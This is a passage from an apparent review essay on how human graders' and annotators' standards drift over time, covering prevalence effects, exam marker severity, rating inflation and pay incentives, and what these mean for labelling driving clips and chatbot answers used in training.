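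Weak preferences are the least stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had at first only slightly preferred an answer preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases. A grader who picks answer A with 80% probability each time, independently, gives the same verdict twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two graders who each pick A with that probability also agree 68% of the time, so graders with identical standards can often disagree.

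Of the four studies in the table, Markiewicz and colleagues' provides the most information about the direction of change. Their annotators assigned almost the same number of technique labels in both rounds (1,821 and 1,816), but they used "labeling" 46% more often in the second round and "liking" 25% less often. The most common single switch was from "liking" to "labeling". Experts also marked more techniques per text the second time, while non-experts marked fewer. A grading team could similarly become stricter about tailgating and more relaxed about stop signs without changing its overall acceptance rate.

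The researchers attribute the changes mainly to growing competence. Annotators became faster and more certain, and a language model matched a separate test set slightly better when given 30 of the later examples than when given 30 early ones (0.536 against 0.521 on a measure of overlap). However, the same annotators had labelled the test set between the two rounds, after a question-and-answer session about the task. The later labels would also match the test set better if the annotators' standard had simply shifted after the first round, so the experiment can't separate learning from drift.

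A change can also affect only part of a judgement. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and name the function of each, then do it again months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different names. The changes followed a pattern, in that both readings used much the same functions but started one step apart. With a single reader this is only suggestive, but a driving grader might similarly notice the same roll through the stop line every time and change their mind about what to call it.

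### Similar questions, inconsistent scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people scored chatbot answers or the harmfulness of prompts. Because few people in such datasets score the same thing twice, the researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

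Similar prompts can deserve different scores, so these figures don't show how often people changed their minds. In PluriHarms, only three of the seven pairs of prompts were equivalent in meaning, and none were identical. On the equivalent pairs, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another wording of much the same request.

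PRISM contains 44 cases in which the same person gave different scores to an identical exchange. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores differed, so they show that annotators can be inconsistent but not how often.

The paper also reports that inconsistency is "directionally biased". People with above-median inconsistency rated content as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is a comparison between different people, so it does not show that anyone became more lenient. Part of the link may be a ceiling effect, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether removing such annotators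 would improve a reward model.

### Changes within a single session

Change over time is easier to see when the right answers are known. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* analyses image labels from CIFAR-10H, for which 2,571 crowdworkers each labelled 200 small photographs in one sitting. The 18 workers mentioned earlier, whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points, are 0.7% of the total. If everyone had the average accuracy of 94.9%, chance would produce only one or two drops of that size. Other people stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder images were not the cause.

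One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images and then got sharply worse. Another fell to around 15% accuracy for a short stretch and then recovered completely. Nine of the 18 workers had passed the attention checks, so a threshold on such checks would have missed half of them. The analysis counted only declines, so it doesn't show how many workers improved.

The task, telling a cat from a truck, was easy and required little judgement, but the records show that a session average can hide a large temporary lapse.

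### What hidden repeats can and cannot catch

In the study of annoying phrases, most hidden repeats received the same label both times, even though one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels jumped between batches. In each batch, the researchers took 40 items from early in the order and showed them again later in the same batch, so no repeated item was labeled both before and after the jump.

Even repeats that spanned the shift would probably not have revealed it. A shift of 4.4 percentage points would produce a net change of fewer than 2 labels out of 40, which ordinary inconsistency easily hides. A test for a trend across all of this annotator's labels was inconclusive (p = 0.07).

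The second annotator called 11.5% of uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 11.6% in the second. In a later session, that rate was 17.9%, while the first annotator's fell from 10.0% to 5.0%. The later session used other papers and included AI-written text, so the rates are not strictly comparable. But the second annotator had also called 4 of 100 older uses annoying in the second batch, after none of 143 in the first, and reported finding the phrase more irritating with exposure. This annotator's changes on repeated items went about equally in both directions, as noise would, but their standard may still have been drifting over a longer period.

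The practical lesson for a grading team is to have graders regrade enough old clips, spread across weeks and work shifts. If a grader changes a quarter of their labels on a second look, as in the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, they would have to regrade about 400 clips for a net change of five percentage points towards "good" to be two standard errors from zero. Graders who change fewer labels would need fewer clips.

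### Disagreement as error or as values

Developers who regard disagreement between graders as error will want to remove it by voting, clarifying the instructions or dismissing unreliable graders. Others argue that people legitimately differ about what is offensive, helpful or considerate, and that a majority vote discards the minority's view. If so, developers should keep every grader's label and record who gave it.

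Abercrombie and colleagues proposed having people label the same items again to separate differences in perspective from ambiguity or poor work. If people disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, the disagreement probably reflects their perspectives. If they also change their own answers, the item is ambiguous or the work is poor. In their experiment, 14.5% of texts fell into the first category and 36.5% into the second. But when two researchers checked the scheme by judging whether each text was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their judgements had no significant relation to the categories. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other (κ from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task).

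The study of annoying phrases gives better evidence of lasting differences between annotators. The more tolerant annotator marked 66 uses as annoying, but only 19 of them annoyed the stricter one, who should have been annoyed by all 66 if the two differed only in tolerance. Each annotator was also far more consistent with their own earlier "annoying" labels than with the other person's. They were reacting at least partly to different things, so adjusting for leniency would not reconcile their labels.

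However, raters may disagree consistently without holding different values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would rate consistently, but they would be answering different questions, and the remedy would be a clearer question. Discussions among the safety researchers in *TASTE* showed that some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

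Disagreement between graders can reflect error or a difference in values, depending on what they have to judge. Whether the car stopped is a question of fact, so disagreement about it is error. Whether a driver was right to hesitate for two seconds is partly a matter of values, and averaging the answers would lose information. Whether an illegal but harmless rolling stop counts as "good" falls between the two, because the developer can settle it by writing a rule. If the guideline already requires a full stop, a grader's belief that rolling is fine may be worth knowing about, but it is not a reason to accept the clip.

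### Why agreement is a poor guide to drift

κ can change over time for many reasons besides drift. Suppose two graders each judge 90% of clips correctly, with independent errors. If half the clips are bad, their κ is 0.64. If the drivers improve until only 5% are bad, κ falls to 0.25, even though the graders are as accurate as before.

Staff changes have a similar effect. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement among three annotators fell from 62% in one round to 39% in the next. A new annotator had joined and marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Someone who saw only the agreement figures might have concluded that the team's standard was slipping.

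The effect of timing is harder to interpret. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), κ was 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of each other, and 33 points lower when more than a day separated them. Drift would produce this pattern if annotators' standards change over time and labels given close together reflect similar standards. But the gaps were longest in the later batches, because the annotators were under growing academic pressure, and tiredness or haste alone could have lowered agreement. Agreement as high as 0.98 on the sentiment of tweets might also mean that some annotators worked side by side.

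A steady κ does not rule out drift, because graders who drift together still agree. A grader's agreement with their own earlier labels is more informative, but only if the researcher reports which way the labels changed. A grader who changes 10% of labels from "bad" to "good" and none the other way has the same 90% self-agreement as one who changes 5% each way, but only the first is letting more violations into the training set.

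## Experiments and exam scoring that track a judge's standard over time

Psychologists find out which way a judge's standard moves by changing what the judge sees and observing how the answers change. Exam boards track markers' standards by comparing their scores with a fixed reference, because this year's candidates should face the same standard as last year's.

### When faults become rare or common

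Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and about half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end. For some students, the share of blue dots then fell in steps to 6%, where it stayed from the 351st dot onwards. By the end, these students were more likely to call an in-between dot blue than they had been at the start. Students who saw a constant mix judged the dots the same way throughout.

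Six more experiments varied the design or replaced the dots with computer-generated faces or short research proposals. Each had a comparison group that saw a constant mix.

| Items | People | What the researchers changed | Borderline items at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 21 | Blue fell from 50% to 6% | More called blue |
| Dots | 39 | The same, with a warning that blue would become rarer | More called blue |
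| Dots | 91 | The same, with some people asked to stay consistent and some also offered a bonus | More called blue in every group |
| Dots | 37 | Blue fell gradually for some and abruptly for others | More called blue in both groups |
| Dots | 22 | Blue rose from 6% to 50% | Fewer called blue |
| Faces | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | More called a threat |
| Proposals | 84 | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | More rejected |

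One borderline proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch.

Neither the warning nor the money removed the effect, though the money may have reduced it. Levari and colleagues measure the shift with a regression coefficient, which can be compared within an experiment but not converted into a share of changed answers. The coefficient was 22.0 for students with no special instructions, 27.8 for those asked to be consistent, and 15.3 for those who could also win a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. Each group had only about 23 students, so the differences between groups are less certain than the effect itself.

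This means we should expect graders to become stricter about borderline clips as faults become rarer, and more lenient as they become more common. If a developer improves its search so that fewer bad clips reach the graders, a rolling stop may start to look like a serious fault. If it instead searches for difficult junctions and the queue fills with clips of drivers running red lights, the same rolling stop may look harmless.

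The effect could also make repeated rounds of training on accepted outputs less stable. Suppose the same graders accept rolling stops 0.8 times as often as full stops when rolling stops make up 20% of the clips, but 1.2 times as often when they make up 60%. Rolling stops would then gradually disappear from a dataset that starts at 20% and replace full stops in one that starts at 60%.

### Feedback can reverse the effect

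*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot task online and analysed data from 51 people, some of whom were told after each answer whether it was right. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people without this feedback called more of the borderline dots blue, as in the original experiment, while people with it called fewer of them blue.

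Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback can notice only how rarely they answer "blue", and compensate by giving that answer more often. With feedback, people also notice that a growing share of their mistakes are false alarms, and become more cautious about answering "blue". This caution fits older research on visual search. In a simulated baggage-screening task, for example, people missed many more weapons when only 2% of bags contained one than when half did.

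So a grader who is told after every clip whether a supervisor agrees might become more lenient as faults become rare. This effect can persist after the feedback stops. In a second experiment, people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, and those who started with feedback showed no shift towards the rare category when they later worked without it. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports similarly persistent effects in judgements of skin lesions. A training session with constant feedback on mostly good clips could therefore leave graders too lenient when they return to ordinary work.

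Automatic judges may err in the same direction as people who receive feedback. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a tiny neural network on correct labels and tested it after one category had become rare. It recognised only 61% of the rare items but nearly all of the common ones. Because the network was so small, the result is only weak evidence about the large models that developers might use as judges.

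### Replications and limits

The colour effect has replicated well. Lyu and colleagues replicated it, and *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two more replications. Evidence from social judgements is less consistent. Albrecht and Spektor describe earlier studies in which the effect appeared when people judged women's bodies but not men's. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that older adults in particular do not seem susceptible.

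Clearer Thinking, an organisation that reruns psychology experiments, failed to replicate a study in which young women judged whether bodies were overweight while thin bodies became more common. The original study found a clear effect among 419 participants. In the 2024 rerun with 201 participants, the effect was in the same direction but about a seventh of the size and not statistically significant (p = 0.26). Clearer Thinking doesn't regard this as strong evidence against the effect, because the bodies that people found hardest to classify were in the group the experiment had made rare, so participants saw too few of them for a sensitive test.

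Albrecht and Spektor discuss one explanation, range–frequency theory, in which people judge an item partly by its rank among the items they have seen and partly by its position between the extremes. In a later experiment that they cite, Levari extended the range of the rare category as it became rarer, and the effect shrank or disappeared. Including a few very bad clips might similarly keep graders from becoming stricter when ordinary faults are rare, but this extrapolates from an experiment with dots.

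### The influence of the previous item

A clip's score may depend on the items just before it as well as on prevalence across the whole queue. In a contrast effect, a judge's score moves away from the quality of the preceding performances, so an average performance scores higher after a poor one. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) reviews three experiments in which examiners assessed trainee doctors. All three found contrast effects, which were typically moderate, at 0.6 standard deviations. In one experiment, contrast explained 24% of the variation in scores, while consistent differences in harshness between examiners explained 18%.

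Essay markers show the same tendency. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, describes a 1984 study in which markers scored an essay higher after reading a poor one, even when they had model essays to refer to.

However, Yeates and colleagues found no contrast effect in a real exam. They placed videos of student performances among the live candidates, so that different examiners scored the same video after stronger or weaker students. Scores averaged 19.5 after stronger students and 18.9 after weaker ones, out of a maximum of 27. The difference could easily be due to chance and, if anything, scores shifted towards the standard of the preceding students. The researchers suggest that the students may have been too similar to produce contrast, or that detailed criteria for each task prevented it.

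In some settings, judgements are pulled towards the previous item, an effect called assimilation. Levari and colleagues cite work on sequential judgements of Olympic performances that reports both assimilation and contrast. Most of the evidence here points to contrast, but how strong the contrast is depends on the task.

Other researchers attribute the whole prevalence effect to the influence of earlier items and answers on the next judgement. This influence operates even when the mix stays constant. If they are right, shuffling the queue will turn much of the influence of neighbouring clips into random error, but it can't prevent a shift when the mix changes. Sorting the queue by driver or junction is worse than shuffling it, because a rolling stop from a reckless driver would always follow that driver's more serious faults.

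### Observers who drift together

In the early 1970s, psychologists who trained observers to record behaviour in classrooms and homes noticed what they called observer drift. O'Leary and Kent described pairs of observers who checked their records against each other and kept agreeing while both moved away from the original definitions. Different pairs could drift in different directions. In an experiment published in 1970, Reid found that observers were much less reliable when they believed nobody was checking their work than when they knew someone was.

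Both findings make announced double grading a less reliable way for a team to monitor itself. Partners can develop a standard that only they share, and they grade more carefully when they know they are being checked. Using graders from other teams, and making checks look like ordinary work, would give more accurate results.

More recent studies show that good initial training is not enough to prevent drift. In *Good role models?*, a video study of how parents brush their teeth, every examiner passed a demanding calibration test before starting. A second examiner later coded ten randomly chosen videos without seeing the original codes, and the comparison revealed drift in the examiner who had coded brushing movements.

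Standards do not always drift. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* found minimal variation in how matches were coded over nine months, but it also describes an earlier study of athletes' behaviour in which agreement had slipped after one week. A grading team can't rely on a standard interval between checks until it has measured how fast its own graders drift.

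### When a changed standard is an improvement

Graders can also change their minds for good reasons. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied developers who graded a language model's outputs to build automatic checks. Working through the outputs helped the developers revise their criteria as they went. The researchers call this criteria drift and compare it to a teacher updating a marking scheme after seeing which mistakes students make.

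Some criteria depended on the particular outputs, so replacing the model could change the criteria again. Shankar and colleagues say the criteria might have settled if participants had graded for an hour or two. They also saw participants grade inconsistently, so not every change was a refinement. The study was small and qualitative, and it did not test whether the revised criteria were better. Markiewicz and colleagues tried to show such an improvement in a dialogue-labelling experiment, but could not distinguish it from a mere change of standard.

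A grader reviewing driving clips might notice after 50 of them that a hedge at some junctions could hide a cyclist, and start rejecting rolling stops there. This is learning, because the grader can state a reason and apply it to the earlier clips. A grader who accepts more rolling stops only when many clips are waiting to be graded has not learned anything about driving. Cases in between are difficult to judge because a person whose standard has slipped can often come up with a reason afterwards.

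One possible test is to have the grader judge old and new clips again, mixed in random order, under ordinary conditions. If the grader applies the new standard to all of them and can defend it, the change was probably well considered. If the grader stops applying the new standard once the long queue is gone, the working conditions caused the change.

Even when a judge's standard really improves, the dataset is inconsistent until someone regrades the old clips, just as it is after a new guideline. Shankar and colleagues likewise suggest having people reassess outputs after their criteria change.

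### How exam researchers model severity

Exam researchers call a marker's tendency to give low scores severity. Their usual model assumes that each marker's severity is fixed, and Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, lets it change over time. For a pass/fail grade, the formula reduces to

log(chance of pass / chance of fail) = 1.7 × (θ − βₜ)

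where θ is the quality of the performance, βₜ is the marker's severity in period t (an hour, a day or a session), and 1.7 is a scaling constant. In each period, severity follows a normal distribution centred on its value in the previous period, with a standard deviation σ that differs between markers. A marker with a σ near zero is stable.

A performance exactly at the marker's standard (θ = βₜ) has a 50% chance of passing, which rises to 70% if severity falls by 0.5. The same fall in severity raises the chance for a performance two units above the standard only from 97% to 99%, so borderline items change most in this model too. Small steps can add up to a shift of this size, since with σ = 0.1 the total change after 25 periods has a standard deviation of 0.5.

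Scores alone can't show whether markers became more lenient or candidates improved, so the model needs some link between periods. An analyst has to either assume that the candidates' average quality stayed the same or have markers grade some of the same papers in both periods.

*Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) distinguishes drift within a scoring session from changes between sessions, and grading teams need to check for both.

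### How much exam scores drift

Yeates and colleagues' embedded videos give unusually direct evidence of drift, because the recorded performances could not change. Examiners became stricter by 1.3 points, giving the same videos an average of 19.9 points early in a session and 18.6 late in it. Almost a quarter of all performances were close enough to the pass mark for a change of that size to alter the result. The researchers are cautious, because the live and video scores combined showed no clear trend (p = 0.09).

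Earlier studies of similar exams found that scores changed in opposite directions. According to Yeates and colleagues' review, scores in one exam rose by 0.88% per station, so students scored 8.8% higher on a station at the end than at the start. In another, scores fell by 3.27% between the first and last groups. Neither study held the performances fixed, so the students themselves may have changed.

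Drift looks much smaller in large school tests. In *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), Measurement Incorporated describes its own staff's research on three years of scoring in several US states. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, markers of short English answers became slightly stricter, and essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales that span 432 to 582 points.

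This is reassuring for students, but less so for developers of driving systems. A test result combines many items, so drifts in different directions can cancel out, but when a single grader decides whether to keep a clip, nothing offsets that grader's leniency. If the drift affects only one kind of violation, an average over all clips will hide it.

Individual markers are also less stable than such totals suggest. Park describes a study of 16 markers and 8,285 pupils in which the same marker's severity varied from day to day over seven days. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individual markers were not stable from year to year. The group became more stable when its members stayed and less stable when many newcomers joined. A grading company with high turnover is therefore likely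 to see its standard shift even if its long-serving graders change little.

Markers can drift in their ability to tell good essays from bad ones as well as in their severity. In Park's simulations, changes in severity barely affected how accurately a statistical model classified essays, while changes in this ability had a larger effect. Severity probably had little effect largely because the model estimates each marker's cutoffs along with the quality of the essays. A filter that simply takes the grader's yes or no doesn't estimate cutoffs, so it isn't protected against changes in severity.

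### Finding drift and correcting it

Exam boards find drift by mixing anchor items, called seed scripts or validity papers, into the work examiners mark. *Inter-rater Reliability* (2013) compared examiners' marks on seed scripts with "definitive marks" set in advance. *Changes in the severity of marking* describes a similar system in England in 2008, which compared markers' scores with an expert panel's.

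The number of anchor clips a driving project needs depends on the size of the change it wants to detect. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of violating clips at first and 20% later, which in the earlier example raised the share of violations in the training set from 14% to 25%. With 100 violating anchor clips in each period, that change is two standard errors from zero. Ten graders who each see ten of these clips per period would give roughly the same precision for the team's average. Clips with perfect stops can't be used to measure tolerance for rolling stops. Anchors also change the mix of clips that graders see, so their share of the queue should stay constant.

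Correcting the drift is harder. Park reviews several attempts:

- Repeated training sessions did not remove differences in severity between markers of an English test for health workers.
- Feedback on their own severity helped some markers more than others, and significant drift remained.
- In a follow-up, feedback during scoring seemed to bring markers closer to the average, but a controlled test did not bear this out.
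- Statistical adjustment for each marker's known severity improved scores within one or two months. After five or six months, the old estimates were useless or even made the scores worse.

These results favour measuring a judge's standard frequently over calibrating it once at the start. Training may still be worthwhile, since Park also cites a study in which trained markers were more reliable than untrained ones.

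Re-scoring old exam papers is a more direct way to correct for changes in marking. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes how researchers adjusted a state exam's second-year results after the first year's test was re-scored. If new markers give an old essay three points where the original markers gave it four, the difference comes from the marking, because the essay is the same.

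The same method would work for driving clips only if the developer kept the rejected ones. If graders in September review clips accepted in March and reject some, that would suggest the standard has become stricter. Without the rejected clips, though, they can't detect a more lenient standard, because they can't check whether they would now accept clips that were rejected in March. An exam board can also add half a point to every score from a strict marker, but a developer with only yes/no decisions has no scores to adjust and has to regrade the affected clips or give them less weight in training.

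### From dots and essays to driving clips

Like the students in the dot task, people who grade driving clips make many quick yes/no judgements, often without learning whether they were right. But the students saw each dot for half a second and had no definition of blue, while graders can replay a clip and consult a guideline, which should help them hold a steady standard. Graders also work for months, often with quotas to meet or pay that depends on their work. Experiments that last an hour or so can't show whether a shift fades, settles or keeps growing over months.

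Exam scoring is closer to grading driving demonstrations in duration and in its use of written criteria, but exam markers have to judge qualities that no instrument measures, such as clarity or clinical skill. A driving grader can check some facts in the car's log, such as whether the car stopped, and that record will be the same in March and September. The acceptance standard therefore matters mainly for questions the log can't settle, such as whether the driver approached too fast for the conditions or had a good reason to cross a line.

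## Field evidence on pay, pressure and instructions

Students in the dot experiments had little to lose by giving a wrong answer. People who grade for a living may earn less if they work slowly, have their work rejected by a client or disagree with their colleagues. The risk of losing pay can change a grader's answer without changing their opinion of the clip, and the label records only the answer.

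### How incentives favour particular answers

Pressure to work quickly favours whichever answer takes the least work. Suppose a grader needs 20 seconds to accept a clip and 60 to reject it, because a rejection requires a written reason. A grader who rejects 30% of clips grades about 112 clips an hour, while one who rejects 10% grades 150. If the company pays per clip, the second grader earns a third more. *DriveJudge* avoided this imbalance by asking for a brief reason with either answer.

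The closest experimental test varied effort rather than speed. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 crowdworkers checked greenhouse gas figures presented as AI extractions from company reports, with errors planted by the researchers. Some workers, chosen at random, only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while the rest also had to supply the right ones. Those with the extra work flagged fewer figures overall, so they missed more errors but also wrongly flagged fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%, a difference that disappeared after controlling for workers' characteristics), so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed that the extra work had made them more lenient.

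Pay for matching the majority creates a different problem. A grader who thinks a rolling stop should fail, but expects 70% of colleagues to accept it, is more likely to earn the bonus by accepting the clip. If everyone reasons this way, agreement goes up, but the labels record what graders believe about each other. No public experiment seems to isolate this effect in graders. A milder version arises when the "right" answer is itself a majority verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), fact-checkers could earn a bonus for accuracy, which meant agreeing with the majority of three specially trained raters. Looking up the facts was probably still their best strategy, but graders can't look up whether a driver handled a junction well.

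Fear of rejection gives workers a reason to guess what the client wants, even when that differs from the written guideline. Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* explains that when a client rejects many tasks at once, workers often lose their wages and their standing on the platform. DeepMind responded by banning mass rejections made without a reason and by paying workers for their time unless there is clear evidence of fraud. This evidence documents the threat to workers, but not how it affects their labels.

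The effect of sympathy is much better documented, because online marketplaces have years of ratings from customers who knew that someone could lose work over a low score.

### Reputation inflation in online marketplaces

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote tasks such as programming and data entry, then rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. The platform revealed both sides' ratings at the same time, so employers did not have to fear a bad rating in return.

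Ratings also go up when the work gets better. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked for other measures of satisfaction that raters were under less pressure to inflate.

One platform asked employers for a private rating of each worker as well as a public one, and promised not to show the private rating to workers or other employers. Over nine months, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly, and the gap grew to 3.5 percentage points. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Almost no employers rated a worker well in private and badly in public.

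The other measure used the written comments, which cover the whole period. The researchers trained a model on early comments to predict their star ratings, then applied it to later ones. Between early 2006 and early 2016, the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but by the early standard the later comments would have earned only 4.25. Falling standards therefore account for 0.61 of the 0.90-star rise, or about two thirds. The average rating from employers who called the work "terrible" also rose, from 1.4 stars in 2008 to 2.4 in 2015.

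This method assumes that comments kept their meaning. If standards for written praise also fell, which is likely, two thirds is an underestimate. But the figure has changed between versions of the analysis. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards, while the published article, *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022), concludes that inflation explains "much" of it.

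Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces the researchers had data for, but they could not separate the causes there. A rise alone is weak evidence of falling standards. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017), for example, attributes an increase in sellers' ratings to low-rated sellers leaving. Departures can't fully explain the rise in the labour market, where ratings also rose among workers on their first job.

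A change in March 2015 helps identify the cause. The platform began showing future employers each worker's average private score. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so that workers could not trace a score to one employer. The scores then rose relative to the written comments, by about 0.07 points on a ten-point scale at first and another 0.01 each month. These increases are small, but the anonymity makes them hard to explain by fear of revenge. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers largely wanted to avoid harming workers' prospects. Another possibility they mention is that workers had started telling employers how much the scores mattered.

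In their model, an employer who had a bad experience reports it honestly only if

b > c · Δw

where b is the benefit the employer gets from being honest, Δw is the income the worker loses through a bad mark, and c is the share of that loss that the employer feels. The researchers argue that inflation feeds itself, because once most workers have five stars, even a slightly lower rating does real damage. Their formal model, which has only good and bad marks, contains a brake as well. As more employers hide bad experiences, a good mark becomes less impressive, so a bad one costs the worker less by comparison. With the values they use as an illustration, where a successful job is worth 1, the loss is 0.36 if everyone is honest and 0.18 if nobody is. This fits the data, in which ratings rose fastest in 2007 and later levelled off, although ratings close to the maximum have to level off anyway.

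Sympathy should matter less in driving data, because most people who grade driving clips never meet the driver, and a rejected clip usually costs the driver nothing. It could matter a lot where contractors review each other's written answers and a rejection costs a colleague money. Paying for rejected work, as DeepMind does, would remove that reason for leniency. The inequality could also apply to graders who have to defend each rejection to a supervisor, since a bad mark makes more work for them.

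Better wording can slow rating inflation. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) cites a randomised trial on an online labour market in which answer options such as "the best I have ever hired" significantly reduced inflated ratings. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), which tested new rating questions on such a market, found no visible inflation over 90 days. But clients who rated often did become more generous, possibly by a full point after 100 ratings. Part of this increase may reflect real satisfaction, if experienced clients choose better workers. Still, a driving grader can reach 100 grades in one shift, so a 90-day test on occasional raters is weak evidence of how long a new scale would keep working in a grading team.

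### Five-star driving

Ride-hailing ratings matter here because Tesla reportedly told its graders to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) compared passengers' ratings with phone sensor data from more than two million UberX trips in Chicago. Most trips received five stars. Among trips by the same driver with similar routes and times, a one-standard-deviation increase in hard braking went with a rating 0.004 stars lower. The same increase in journey time, relative to Uber's estimate, went with a drop of 0.023 stars, almost six times as much. Passengers also preferred a steady, medium speed.

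These effects are small partly because so few passengers gave anything but five stars. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Uber warns drivers with low ratings and may eventually remove them, so sympathy may be keeping ratings high here too. Five stars therefore seems to mean mainly that the passenger had no complaint. Most passengers have no reason to complain about a rolling stop at an empty junction, which gets them there slightly sooner. The sensor data covered braking, acceleration, phone use and speed relative to other traffic, but not whether drivers obeyed signs.

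The 2019 draft also reported that UberX drivers drove better than licensed taxi drivers. A later version, *Service Quality on Online Platforms* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2024), describes the two groups' driving as comparable. It still finds that drivers improve after warnings about low ratings and respond to what passengers like. Ratings can therefore improve driving, but only in ways that passengers notice and care about.

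### Experiments with bonuses and questions

Bonuses for accuracy have mostly been a disappointing remedy for the distortions that pay can cause in grades. Beck and colleagues told half of their workers that the most accurate 10% would receive an extra £0.75, and this made no meaningful difference. The incentive was weak, averaging 7.5 pence per person on top of a £1.95 fee. Many workers may also have lacked the understanding to do better. Workers caught 82% of the errors that involved a mistyped or invented figure, but only 31% of those that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

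A much larger bonus had little more effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters checked a chatbot's statements and received a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The comparison covers statements on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence.

| Ratings compared | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help, all statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |
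| No AI help, statements the AI misjudged | 61.4% | 67.1% |
| With search results and quotations found by the AI | 73.3% | 72.4% |

Only the difference in the middle row is statistically significant (p = 0.049). The AI misjudged about 40% of the statements, so a gain of nearly six points on those should have raised overall accuracy by more than two points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, which suggests that the bonus did not improve accuracy on the other statements. The bonus may have made people try harder on difficult items, but this needs replication because the result is borderline and comes from one of several comparisons.

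Other studies are less informative about bonuses. In *ChatBench* (2025), people answered maths questions alone or with a chatbot, and a pilot study that paid for correct answers produced higher accuracy than an unpaid one in 19 of 27 comparisons. However, the pilots were separate, so their participants may have differed in other ways. In an experiment from *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 people labelled data about the safety of AI answers and earned a bonus if they got two hidden test questions right. Those who did were also more accurate on the other questions, which shows that test questions can identify good annotators. Since everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment doesn't show whether the money improved anyone's work.

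Earlier research is mixed too. Beck and colleagues cite one study in which performance pay increased engagement and two in which it had no effect, and report that higher fixed pay does not consistently improve labels. Bonus size may partly explain the mixed results. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of 88 papers on people who make decisions with AI help, found that researchers usually set the maximum bonus by rule of thumb. These experiments also mostly measure accuracy, which can stay the same while graders become more lenient.

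The question graders answer may matter more than the bonus. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that annotators label objects differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether the object breaks a rule that depends on the same facts. Using the factual labels to train a model to judge rule-breaking introduced a notable error. If a driving project switched halfway from "Did the car stop?" to "Did the driver break the rule?", its labels could shift even if no grader's standard had changed.

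### Working conditions of chatbot raters

Companies sometimes openly change the rules for raters. GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates answers from Google's Gemini models, used to tell raters to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. It reversed this instruction before 2025, according to an Android Authority report based on a TechCrunch investigation. Raters now grade specialist answers they would previously have skipped, so average ratings could jump even if no rater's standard drifted.

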